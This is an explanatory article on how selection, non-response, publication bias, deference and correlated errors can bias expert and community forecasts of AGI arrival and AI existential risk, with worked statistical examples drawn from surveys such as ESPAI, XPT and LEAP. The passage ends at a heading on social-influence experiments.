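# Bias in expert and community forecasts about AI and the long-term future, and how to detect it

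## What it means for a forecast to be biased

Researchers, company leaders and experienced forecasters publish predictions of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach certain levels of ability, how dangerous it will be and how the long-term future will go. Many of these predictions are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at most intellectual work. A forecast of when AI will reach a given level is called a timeline, and is usually stated as a median year or a probability by some date. Other predictions are about existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI is informally called "p(doom)". Most of these forecasts come from small groups of people who know one another and read the same work, so the forecasters may also share mistakes.

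A systematic bias is an error in the same direction across forecasts or forecasters, so averaging does not remove it. Careful and sincere people can hold biased views. Forecasts can be biased toward dates that are too early or too late and, separately, toward too much alarm or too little. For example, a company founder may expect AGI within five years and expect it to go well, while a safety researcher agrees about the date but fears the result. Either of them could be biased, and so could a sceptic who thinks AGI is far off and unlikely to be dangerous.

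### Who makes the forecasts

AI researchers build the systems and publish papers on them. AI safety researchers, many of whom are also AI researchers, work on preventing advanced AI from causing serious harm. The leaders of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind see results that outsiders do not, and they raise money based on what they expect. All three groups count as domain experts, chosen for their knowledge of the subject rather than for a record of accurate forecasts. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions, mostly geopolitical. Surveys also include members of the public, usually for comparison.

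Many people who forecast the long-term effects of AI belong to the effective altruist, rationalist or longtermist communities, or have worked closely with them. Effective altruists use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of time or money. Rationalists, who gather around the online forum LessWrong, try to reason better and often put numbers on their beliefs. Longtermists believe that improving the far future is among the most important moral tasks of the present. The communities overlap a good deal, and their members built and funded much of the AI safety field.

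Four sources supply most of the data. The oldest is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the project AI Impacts sends to researchers who publish at leading AI venues. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which covers the 2024 round, lists earlier rounds with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The 2023 survey asked about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the combined answer was a 50% chance by 2047, compared with 2060 in the 2022 survey.

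In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), superforecasters and specialists spent four months explaining their probabilities for various threats to humanity to each other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run.

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel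 members will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These years are conditional on that agreement, so a forecaster who held exactly the experts' numbers would put only 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% on AGI by 2050. The public expects slower progress. Asked when an AI model will succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, the median member of the public answered 2037, the median expert 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028.

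Metaculus is an online platform that combines many people's forecasts into a community prediction. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that its median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, and that its criteria set a lower bar than many definitions of AGI. Metaculus and ESPAI asked different questions, so the gap between 2033 on Metaculus and 2047 in ESPAI is not by itself a sign that either group of forecasters is biased.

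### Systematic bias and random error

Suppose an AI system will first pass some agreed test in 2040, and 100 people forecast the year in advance. They all rely on the same slightly pessimistic account of progress, which shifts every forecast eight years later. Each person also makes an independent error, as likely to be early as late, with a standard deviation of ten years. One forecaster says 2035 and another says 2061.

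In the average, the personal errors largely cancel. Their typical size shrinks with the square root of the number of people, from ten years to 10/√100 = 1 year. The shared eight years sit in every single forecast, so they sit in the average too, and the crowd's answer comes out close to 2048. The total error combines the two parts as the square root of the sum of their squares:

| Forecasts averaged | Personal error remaining | Shared lean remaining | Typical total error |
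|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 8 years | 12.8 years |
| 100 | 1 year | 8 years | 8.1 years |
| 10,000 | 0.1 years | 8 years | 8.0 years |

Increasing the number of forecasters from 100 to 10,000 improves the combined forecast by only about three weeks. Using the median instead of the mean does not help either, because the bias has shifted everyone's forecast.

A large sample can even mislead. With 100 forecasters, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 2046 to 2050, which looks precise but excludes the true year. The interval estimates the average forecast among forecasters of this kind, not when the event will happen. Grace and colleagues similarly caution that the band around the 2023 forecast in their chart is narrower than the one for 2022 because more people answered, not because their predictions converged.

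The wisdom of crowds is the popular idea that the average of many guesses tends to be accurate, usually explained by individual errors cancelling out. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) points out that the errors cancel only if the guesses centre on the truth. Forecasters' guesses often fail to meet this condition. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) includes a statistical test of economists' forecasts, and for 85% of the collective predictions, the result was one that unbiased forecasters would produce less than 5% of the time.

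Economists can all miss in the same direction because of an unforeseeable shock, or because they copied one another. One collective miss is therefore weak evidence of a lasting bias, and a run of misses on the same side is much better evidence. A group can also lean in different directions on different subjects. The combined forecasts for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* were about right on AI test scores, too low on revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

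Averaging can still help. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, 2014) calls a crowd wise if its combined judgement has a smaller expected squared error than the judgement of a member drawn at random. The 100 forecasters in the example easily meet this definition, even though their average is still eight years off. Its expected squared error is 65, compared with 164 for a single member drawn with equal probability.

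### Calibration and the Brier score

When someone forecasts the year of an event, the error is the number of years between the forecast and the event. A single probability is harder to score, because an event given a 10% chance may happen even if 10% was the right estimate. Probabilities therefore have to be assessed over many forecasts. They are calibrated if they match how often the events happen, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance occur.

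Suppose a forecaster considers 200 statements of the form "an AI system will pass this test by December" and assigns a probability of 70% to half of them and 30% to the other half. The table shows three possible results.

| Probability given | Come true if calibrated | Come true if leaning toward "yes" | Come true if overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (100 statements) | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| 30% (100 statements) | 30 | 10 | 50 |

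The forecaster who leans toward "yes" gives probabilities that are consistently 20 points too high, which on questions like these means expecting progress too soon. The overconfident forecaster doesn't lean either way, having expected 100 of the 200 statements to come true when 100 did, but the statements this person rated likely came true no more often than those rated unlikely. Both forecasters are badly calibrated, but only the one who leans toward "yes" is biased in the sense that matters here.

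The Brier score measures the accuracy of each forecast. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time, so 0.25 is a natural baseline to beat.

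The overconfident forecaster in the table has an average Brier score of 0.29, which is worse than always answering 50%. The calibrated forecaster and the one who leans toward "yes" both average 0.21. They tie because the outcomes in the second forecaster's column happened to be easier to predict. That forecaster would have scored 0.17 by lowering every probability 20 points, to 50% and 10%. A forecaster can therefore have a respectable Brier score despite a large bias. Finding the bias requires comparing the probabilities with the frequencies. Two forecasters can be ranked fairly only if they answer the same questions.

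### Why these forecasts are hard to check

All of this assumes that we can compare forecasts with outcomes, but for the most important forecasts the outcomes will not be known in time to be useful. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), LEAP panellists considered an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if AI progress is rapid up to 2030, and at 2% if it is slow. Nobody can score either forecast now. The corresponding forecasts for 2030 were 1% and 0.08%, but if no catastrophe happens by then, that result will fit both almost perfectly.

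Bias is hard to detect from outcomes when an event can happen at most once, and if the event is human extinction, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Suppose one person puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 1% and another puts it at 10%. If no catastrophe occurs, their Brier scores will be 0.0001 and 0.01, both excellent. Ruling out the 10% forecast by outcomes alone would take about thirty independent centuries without a catastrophe, since a 10% risk per century would still leave about a 4% chance of thirty safe centuries.

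Forecasts of AGI's arrival have the same problem in a milder form. Sarma and colleagues point out that it is a one-time event that has not occurred, so no forecaster has a record on it. Forecasters do have records on short-range, well-defined questions, but someone who is well calibrated on next year's test scores may be poorly calibrated on the date of AGI. Karger and colleagues likewise acknowledge limits on how well even skilled forecasters can predict rare or unprecedented events. Short-range records are still evidence of a forecaster's general judgement, but how far that evidence applies to forecasts of AGI is an open question.

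It is also hard to decide which forecasters to trust. Grace and colleagues say the ESPAI respondents are experts in AI research, not in AI forecasting. Superforecasters are skilled at forecasting but lack expertise in AI research. According to Sarma and colleagues, there is no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each kind of expertise in forecasts about AGI.

The people who know most also tend to have the most at stake. For example, the best data on how far AI is speeding up AI research is held by the companies that build it, and outsiders learn about it largely from employees who have reasons to emphasise AI's contribution. Safety researchers have careers that make more sense if the danger is real. A professor who has argued for years that current methods are a dead end has a reputation to protect. Such a stake is a reason to check for bias, but it doesn't show how large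 any bias is. Excluding everyone with a stake would exclude most of the people who have seen the evidence.

Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, defends the survey's methods in *FAQ* but recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates. *FAQ* also gives the best reason for collecting them, which is that a government deciding whether to rush a technology or regulate it is already relying on somebody's guess about the future, usually one that nobody has written down.

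## Who joins the field, who answers and who gets published

A group's average forecast can be biased even when every member reasons well, because people's opinions affect whether anyone hears from them. This is selection bias, where the people heard from hold different views from the group they are meant to represent. It can arise at each stage: people enter a field partly because of what they expect from it, only a minority of them answer surveys, and even fewer publish their own forecasts.

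### Entering a field

Suppose 1,000 people have each thought a little about some danger from AI. Half put the risk at 20% and half at 1%, so the average is 10.5%. People who think a danger is large have more reason to work on it, so suppose 10% of those who say 20% form a new field, joined by only 1% of those who say 1%. The field has 50 members who say 20% and five who say 1%. Its average is (50 × 20% + 5 × 1%) / 55 = 18.3%, although nobody has reasoned badly or changed their mind.

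With an even split to begin with, the result depends only on how much likelier one side is to enter than the other:

| Entry rate of people who say 20% | Entry rate of people who say 1% | Average in the field |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10.5% |
| 10% | 5% | 13.7% |
| 10% | 1% | 18.3% |
| 1% | 10% | 2.7% |

The last row could describe a company that builds the technology, if people who fear it prefer to work elsewhere. The same 1,000 people could staff a safety institute with an average estimate of 18% and a company with an average under 3%. In both places, ten out of eleven colleagues would agree with one another, and they would probably take that agreement as evidence that they are right.

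Selection can also turn random errors into a shared lean. Suppose forecasters make personal errors with a standard deviation of ten years, as in the earlier example of the AI test, but have no shared lean. If the errors follow a bell curve and only the half with the earliest dates go into AI research, the entrants' forecasts will be eight years too early on average. If only the earliest tenth go in, the average will be more than 17 years too early.

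AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* applies this reasoning to timelines, where "optimistic" means expecting human-level AI soon. People who expect fast progress are more likely to go into AI, and those who think human-level AI is feasible soon are more likely to specialise in AGI. They may change their minds because of what they learn there, so the proper comparison is with random people who became equally well informed, but nobody has assembled such a group.

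A rougher comparison is possible with a collection of public predictions that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, put together. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* sorts the forecasters by occupation and takes, for each statement, the first year by which the person seemed to think human-level AI more likely than not. These are the results for statements made since 2000:

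| Group | Statements | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |
| All | 41 | 2042 |

AGI researchers expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than other AI researchers did. The earliest forecasts in the two groups were around five years apart, and the latest were at least sixty years apart. The groups were small and made their predictions over at least 12 years, so the exact medians deserve little weight. The overall median of 2042 deserves even less, because it depends heavily on which groups the collection happens to include, as Grace pointed out in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* (2015).

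AI Impacts concluded that forecasts by AI and AGI researchers are probably biased toward early dates, by roughly decades. It attributed most of the gap to the selected group, because removing a few optimists from a large population hardly changes the average of those who remain. In the toy example, removing the 55 people who entered the field lowers the average only from 10.5% for all 1,000 people to 10.0% for the other 945.

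AI Impacts also argued that the selection effect is probably no larger than the gap between groups, because other likely causes, such as wishful thinking, would widen the gap too. But if knowing more about AGI leads people to forecast later dates, it offsets part of the selection effect, which could then be larger than the gap.

The selected group may also have been closer to the truth. Their earlier median of 2033 matches the recent Metaculus date for AGI, though the definitions differ. Selection can make a group unrepresentative without making their forecasts wrong, and it doesn't show whether these researchers knew more than others.

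### Polls of people who are already convinced

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of work on existential risk, surveyed its attendees. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. The survey defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy.

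One critic objected that organisers get such results by inviting people partly because they share a set of ideas, giving them memos by the most central people in that circle, polling them, and then reporting that leaders in the field agree. The critic guessed that the circle represents about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. An organiser agreed that the event selected for these views but doubted that the memos had much influence, since many attendees had probably answered the poll before reading them.

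Another critic noted that the selection also affects timelines. Someone who thinks AGI is very far away has little reason to become an AI safety leader, and people who worry about present-day harms often call themselves AI ethicists and are unlikely to attend such a summit. A commenter on *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* made a similar complaint about surveys of safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, comparing these surveys to using the views of philosophers of religion, most of whom believe in God, to show that most philosophers do.

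The organisers warned that their sample probably leaned toward people who already thought these risks deserved attention. Their survey is good evidence of what this group believes, which matters to anyone who funds or works with the group. It tells us little about how large the risk is beyond the arguments that had already persuaded the attendees.

### Answering a survey

A survey sent to a balanced list of people can still get a lopsided set of answers. Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They asked when machines would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human" and how likely the long-run result was to be an existential catastrophe, assuming such machines exist at some point.

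| Group | Answered | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance | Mean probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 10% | 2050 | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2040 | 18% |

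Attendees of the two sets of conferences knew Müller and Bostrom, who had organised or hosted the events, and they answered far more often than the others invited. The AGI group made up 20% of those invited but gave 42% of the answers. That helps explain why the overall median is 2040, although the medians for the other three groups were 2048 or 2050.

Weighting each group's mean risk estimate by the number of people who answered gives about 17%, close to the published 18%. Weighting by the number invited, which allows for differences in response rates between groups, gives about 12%, a third lower than the published figure. Neither average describes AI researchers in general, because the invitation list was itself an unusual mixture.

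Reweighting assumes that the people in each group who didn't answer think like those who did. Müller and Bostrom worried that people who consider the whole idea unlikely or confused would stay away. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and well-known critic of AI who had been a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, declined to take part, replying, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire."

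To find out whether Dreyfus was typical, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most-cited authors, and pressed them by personal email. Three answered. The one from the philosophy conference gave a date later than that group's median but earlier than its mean. The two from the most-cited group gave dates about 25 years earlier than their group's median. These answers didn't support the worry that non-respondents expect later dates, but Müller and Bostrom acknowledged that three people were too few for a confident judgement. People who shared Dreyfus's opinion of the questionnaire were probably also unwilling to answer the email, so the check would have missed them.

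The 2023 ESPAI team made a more thorough effort to reduce response bias. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to make it harder for people to opt in or out based on their views on risk. After a pilot showed that paying $50 raised the response rate, the team offered the money to everyone. About 15% of those contacted took the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes subsequent headlines reporting that "researchers" think there is a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, a figure that was the median among those who answered.

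Grace gives several reasons to think that worried researchers did not produce this number by answering more often:

- About 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end. Even if the missing 5% were the least concerned of all, and the least concerned 5% of the remainder skipped the extinction question, the median would still be 5%.
- People who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. Concern about AI risk is unlikely to have drawn them to the survey.
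- People who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia were only 84% as likely as average to respond, and they expected advanced AI sooner and gave higher risks. Correcting for their absence would make the results more alarming.

The answers from people who had thought little about the subject are the most persuasive of these, because they bear directly on the suspicion that activists inflated the result. They are less informative about researchers who stay away because they find the topic silly. In 2024 Grace invited non-respondents to explain why they had not responded. Only 12 out of tens of thousands did, and two gave reasons related to their opinions, such as not wanting long-term risks to draw attention away from "systemic problems".

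Grace thinks such objectors might be 10% of non-respondents at most. At a 15% response rate, that would be 8.5% of everyone contacted. If all of them put the risk at zero and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the true median would be at about the 45th percentile of the answers received, which is still 5%.

### Worst-case bounds

All these checks assume something about the people who did not respond. Worst-case bounds avoid this by giving the lowest and highest results that the missing answers could have produced.

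Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed a survey to 1,090 people and received 111 replies, a response rate of 10%. Among those who replied, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The share of everyone invited who agree could therefore be anywhere from about 8%, if none of the people who didn't reply agree, to about 98%, if all of them do.

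If a fraction *r* of those invited respond and a fraction *p* of the respondents agree, agreement among everyone invited lies between *rp* and *rp* + (1 − *r*). The width of this range, 1 − *r*, depends only on the response rate, so inviting ten times as many people at the same rate would not narrow it. A median is even less certain, because if more than half of those invited don't respond, their missing answers could put it almost anywhere.

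Worst-case bounds are useful when few answers are missing, as in Grace's calculation about people who dropped out of ESPAI. They are of little use for a whole survey with a low response rate. Grace cites a review of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26%, which would leave a range 74 percentage points wide. Anyone who accepted only worst-case bounds would have to ignore most survey research.

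They are also rarely the best estimate, because the extremes require an implausibly close link between opinion and response. For agreement on Field's list to be as low as 8%, every single person who agreed must have replied, along with only one in 40 of the rest. People also ignore surveys because they are busy or never see the email. A more useful exercise is to ask how strong the link would have to be to change the conclusion:

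| Response rate of people who agree, relative to the rest | Agreement among everyone invited |
|---|---|
| Half | 87% |
| The same | 77% |
| Twice | 63% |
| Three times | 53% |
| 40 times | 8% |

Agreement among everyone invited would be below half only if people who agree were more than 3.3 times as likely to reply as people who disagree. The ESPAI team found much smaller differences between demographic groups. Women, for example, were about two-thirds as likely as average to respond. Opinions about a survey's subject could affect response more than gender does, so this doesn't rule out a threefold difference, but it makes agreement as low as 40% hard to believe. Field's result suggests that most of the people invited probably agree, but the size of that majority is unknown.

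Even if everyone responded, a survey would describe only the people on its contact list. Most people on Field's list had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Field added about 100 PhD students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts and the safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship programme. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the respondents. Even if all of them agreed with the statement, leaving them out would lower agreement only from 77% to about 75%, so including them cannot explain the majority.

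Following up non-respondents replaces some of these assumptions with data. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people answer a survey and 77 of them agree with a statement. The researchers then get answers from all 50 people in a random sample of the 900 non-respondents, and 30 of the 50 agree with the statement. The best estimate for the whole list is 0.1 × 77% + 0.9 × 60% = 61.7%. The margin of error is about 12 points, so the follow-up narrows the range from 8–98% to roughly 50–74%.

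The gain depends on nearly everyone in the follow-up answering. If only 25 of the 50 reply and 15 of them agree, the share who agree could be anywhere from 30% to 80% among all 50, and anywhere from 35% to 80% on the whole list, before allowing for sampling error. Müller and Bostrom heard from three of their 28, so their follow-up barely narrows the worst-case range. Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50 to take part and measuring how the results change. A survey's budget may well be better spent on getting almost everyone in a small group to respond than on sending thousands more invitations.

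### Publishing a forecast

Many well-known forecasts come from books, articles and interviews by people who had something to say. According to *Forecasting AI Progress*, AI Impacts had counted around 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI by 2018, of varying quality. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* explains why early dates are likely to be overrepresented among them. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has a more urgent reason to write about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, and publishers probably prefer the more alarming book. People also like to say things that others don't already believe, which favours unusual forecasts in general, including very late ones. A sceptic who says "never" may therefore get more attention than a colleague who says 2060.

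Compiling forecasts can add its own bias. The futurist Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to pass for human in conversation. The MIRI collection included Kurzweil's "yes" as a prediction but left out Kapor's "no", because "not by 2029" gives no date. It also included several forecasts of 70 years from a group whose members had apparently chosen between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never". Compilers had kept only the first answer, so the question had largely determined the forecast. AI Impacts later tried to correct such cases.

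Sometimes readers can't correct for missing forecasts because nothing shows that they are missing. AI Impacts imagines ten people who each write a book about the year 2050 and expect human-level AI in ten different decades of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 mention it, and the other five have no reason to. With each forecast set at the middle of its decade, the median of all ten is 2050, but the median of the five in the books is 2025. Asking everyone for the probability that human-level AI will arrive by the same year avoids this problem, because people who doubt it can give a low number instead of saying nothing.

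Surveys should suffer less from publication bias than public statements do, since answering takes little effort, is usually anonymous and doesn't require a surprising claim. AI Impacts therefore compared the two and found that median predicted dates were earlier in public statements. It very roughly estimated the difference at less than a decade, which is smaller than the gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers. But the comparison cannot detect a bias that both sources share, and many of the surveys also went to AI and AGI researchers.

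Small effects at several stages can combine into a large one. Suppose that, of the original 1,000 people, those who put the risk at 20% are twice as likely as the others to enter the field, twice as likely to write about the danger once there, and twice as likely to get published if they do. Any one of these differences alone would raise the average from 10.5% to 13.7%. All three together would make this group eight times as likely to be published and raise the average published forecast to 17.9%, almost as high as when the worried were ten times as likely to enter the field.

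## Deference and evidence counted more than once

Members of a group listen to one another, so their forecasts can converge even if they joined with different views. One reason is deference, which means adopting another person's forecast out of trust, without assessing the evidence oneself. Deferring is often sensible, but if hundreds of people defer to the same few, a survey of all of them contains little more evidence than those few had.

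### Information cascades

The extreme case is an information cascade, in which people act regardless of their own evidence because other people's choices outweigh it. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with three people, Ann, Bob and Carol, who choose in turn between two options. Each sees the earlier choices but not the evidence behind them.

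Suppose several people are deciding whether to say publicly that AGI will arrive before 2040. Before considering any research, they think there is a 50% chance that it will. Each person's private research points to the right answer 70% of the time.

1. Ann has only her own research, so she says what it indicates. Suppose she says yes.
2. Bob can infer what Ann found. If his research also points to yes, he says yes. If it points to no, the two findings cancel and he tosses a coin.
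3. Suppose Bob says yes too. Two yeses in a row happen 59.5% of the time if yes is right and 19.5% of the time if no is right, so Carol now puts yes at 75%. Research of her own that pointed to no would lower this only to 57%, so she says yes whatever she found.
4. Dan knows that Carol would have said yes either way, so he learns nothing from her answer. He faces the same choice as she did, and so does everyone after him.

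If Ann and Bob both say yes, even the hundredth yes adds no evidence to theirs. If they disagree, their answers cancel and Carol is in the same position Ann was. With these numbers, a cascade has begun by the third person 79% of the time and by the fifth 96% of the time, and about one in four cascades ends on the wrong answer. If 100 people had published their research instead, a majority of their findings would have pointed to the right answer more than 99.99% of the time.

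Following the others is the best choice for each person in this story, but it hides that person's own evidence from everyone who comes later.

Cascades are also fragile, as Bikhchandani and colleagues stress. Suppose that after fifty yeses somebody publishes new research that points to no and is as reliable as the rest. The shared probability falls from 75% to 57%, and the next person whose own research points to no will say so. A small piece of news can therefore overturn a nearly unanimous opinion. Strong new evidence also changes many minds at once, so a sudden change of opinion doesn't prove there was a cascade. The Metaculus date for AGI moved decades closer during years of rapid progress in AI, which would fit either explanation.

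Forecasts stated as numbers are less prone to cascades. If Carol could say "57%" instead of "yes", everyone after her could work out that her research had pointed to no, as long as they knew what she had already heard when she gave the number. Evidence would then keep accumulating. But joining a field or signing an open letter is a public yes-or-no decision.

### Counting the same evidence twice

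Someone who gives a date for AGI has often started with a personal impression and then moved it toward the views of people they respect. Listeners seldom know this. Suppose an analyst publishes a detailed report with a median date of 2040. Five readers each give the report a weight of 60% and their own impression 40%, then tell other people the resulting date.

| Person | Independent impression | Date reported |
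|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 2040 | 2040 |
| Reader 1 | 2045 | 2042 |
| Reader 2 | 2050 | 2044 |
| Reader 3 | 2055 | 2046 |
| Reader 4 | 2060 | 2048 |
| Reader 5 | 2070 | 2052 |
| Average | 2053 | 2045 |

A newcomer who talks to all six people hears dates within 12 years of one another, although the six people's independent impressions span 30 years. The analyst is only one of the six, but the analyst's impression has two-thirds of the weight in the average of those dates. If the newcomer then adopts 2045 and repeats it to others, it will sound like a seventh independent opinion.

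Double-counting also makes people too confident. Suppose someone who starts at 50% hears three people each put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If the three had separate evidence and also started at 50%, the odds multiply to 64 to 1, or 98%. If all three got their number from the same report, the person should end up at 80%.

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Sam Clarke guessed that few people who report timelines have formed their own view, and that everything the community knows about timelines might come from about ten people. If so, members would keep hearing the same views and conclude that the question was more or less settled.

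A commenter on the post recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people had said AI was about to reach some threshold. When the commenter asked why, they said that smart people they trusted thought so, and a couple of them traced the view to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, but their opinions together amounted to roughly one person's evidence, and they would probably have agreed just as firmly if he had been wrong.

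### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of independent forecasts that would carry as much information as a given set of correlated ones. Suppose *n* forecasters make errors of the same typical size, with variance σ², and the average correlation between two people's errors is *r*. The error of their average then has variance σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. For *m* independent forecasters it would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives

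*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With 100 forecasters and *r* = 0.5, this is 100/50.5, or about two. With *r* = 0.2 it is 100/20.8, or about five.

| Correlation of errors | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | 1,000 forecasters | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The upper limit is 1/*r*, so even with a correlation of 0.05, which would be hard to notice in ordinary conversation, a crowd of any size counts for at most 20 independent forecasters. In the earlier AI test example, the 100 forecasters had a shared lean of eight years and personal errors of ten. If we treat the lean as one random draw that they all share, *r* = 64/(64 + 100) = 0.39, and the 100 forecasters count for about two and a half independent ones.

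Adding an outsider to a group forecast helps far more than adding another insider. If insiders' errors have a correlation of *r* = 0.5, going from 100 insiders to 1,000 raises the effective sample size from 1.98 to 2.00. Adding one equally skilled outsider with unrelated errors to the original 100 raises it to 2.98, provided the outsider gets a third of the weight rather than the 1/101 a simple average would give. Few surveys would give one person that much weight, and doing so would be a mistake if the outsider were much less accurate than the insiders.

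The formula requires *r*, the correlation between people's errors, not the similarity of their forecasts. Two good thermometers give similar readings even if their errors are unrelated. Nobody can yet measure *r* for forecasts of AGI, because calculating the errors requires knowing the outcomes. The formula is still useful for working out how much a guess about *r* matters. It also applies whatever the cause of the correlation, so it covers people who have never met but make similar errors because they rely on the same chart.

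### Whom people defer to

*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports an October 2022 survey, advertised in a forum post, that 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong answered. Respondents named the people or sources they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. They could also answer "inside view", meaning their own independent impression.

That answer and Ajeya Cotra were the two most common, each at least twice as frequent as any other. Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, had written a long report on "biological anchors", which estimates when AI will become transformative by comparing the computation needed to train it with quantities from biology. Four people formed a middle group, each named about twice as often as anyone further down:

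- Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for early dates
- Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher
- Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI
- Holden Karnofsky, the co-founder of Open Philanthropy

Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order slightly but not the overall pattern.

Some of these people relied on similar assumptions or arguments, so Clarke also grouped them, using judgement rather than the statistical clustering methods described in a later section. Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the biological anchors report went into an Open Philanthropy group, and Yudkowsky and MIRI into another. Kokotajlo and the inside view each had a separate group, and everyone else went into a remaining group. Three of the five leading individuals were therefore in the Open Philanthropy group. Someone who deferred to Cotra first, Karnofsky second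 and Christiano third may have relied on only one line of argument. People deferred less than Clarke had expected to Metaculus and to the surveys of AI researchers that preceded the 2023 ESPAI.

The survey probably understates how much people defer. Anyone could answer, and people with their own views may have been more eager to. Commenters suggested that having an inside view is a mark of status in these communities, and that even in an anonymous survey people may not want to admit to themselves that they lack one. Clarke suspected that some of the people named less often themselves deferred to people in the main groups. The survey also recorded only how people ranked their sources, so a respondent who gave Cotra 90% of the weight looks the same as one who gave her 40%.

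The line between deference and independent judgement is also vague. Someone who has spent an hour with Cotra's report and found it convincing could reasonably say either that they are deferring to it or that they have judged it for themselves. A commenter on Clarke's earlier post warned that people often think they are accepting a technical argument when they are really trusting the person who made it, and usually haven't heard the counterarguments.

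There appears to be no newer survey of this kind, so the best data on deference about timelines are four years old and describe 91 volunteers from two forums. Respondents would probably name different people now. One commenter proposed a better design, in which people give a probability, learn what somebody else thinks and then give a new probability. The size of the change would show how much they defer, without relying on their own description.

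People can also shift their views away from those of people they distrust. Another commenter called this anti-deference, and gave the example of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who doubts that deep learning can lead to AGI. If safety researchers react to Marcus's doubts by expecting AGI even sooner, their errors become correlated, just as if they had all followed the same leader. Sceptics' errors would become correlated in the same way if they dismissed a date because a safety researcher proposed it.

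### Experiments on social influence

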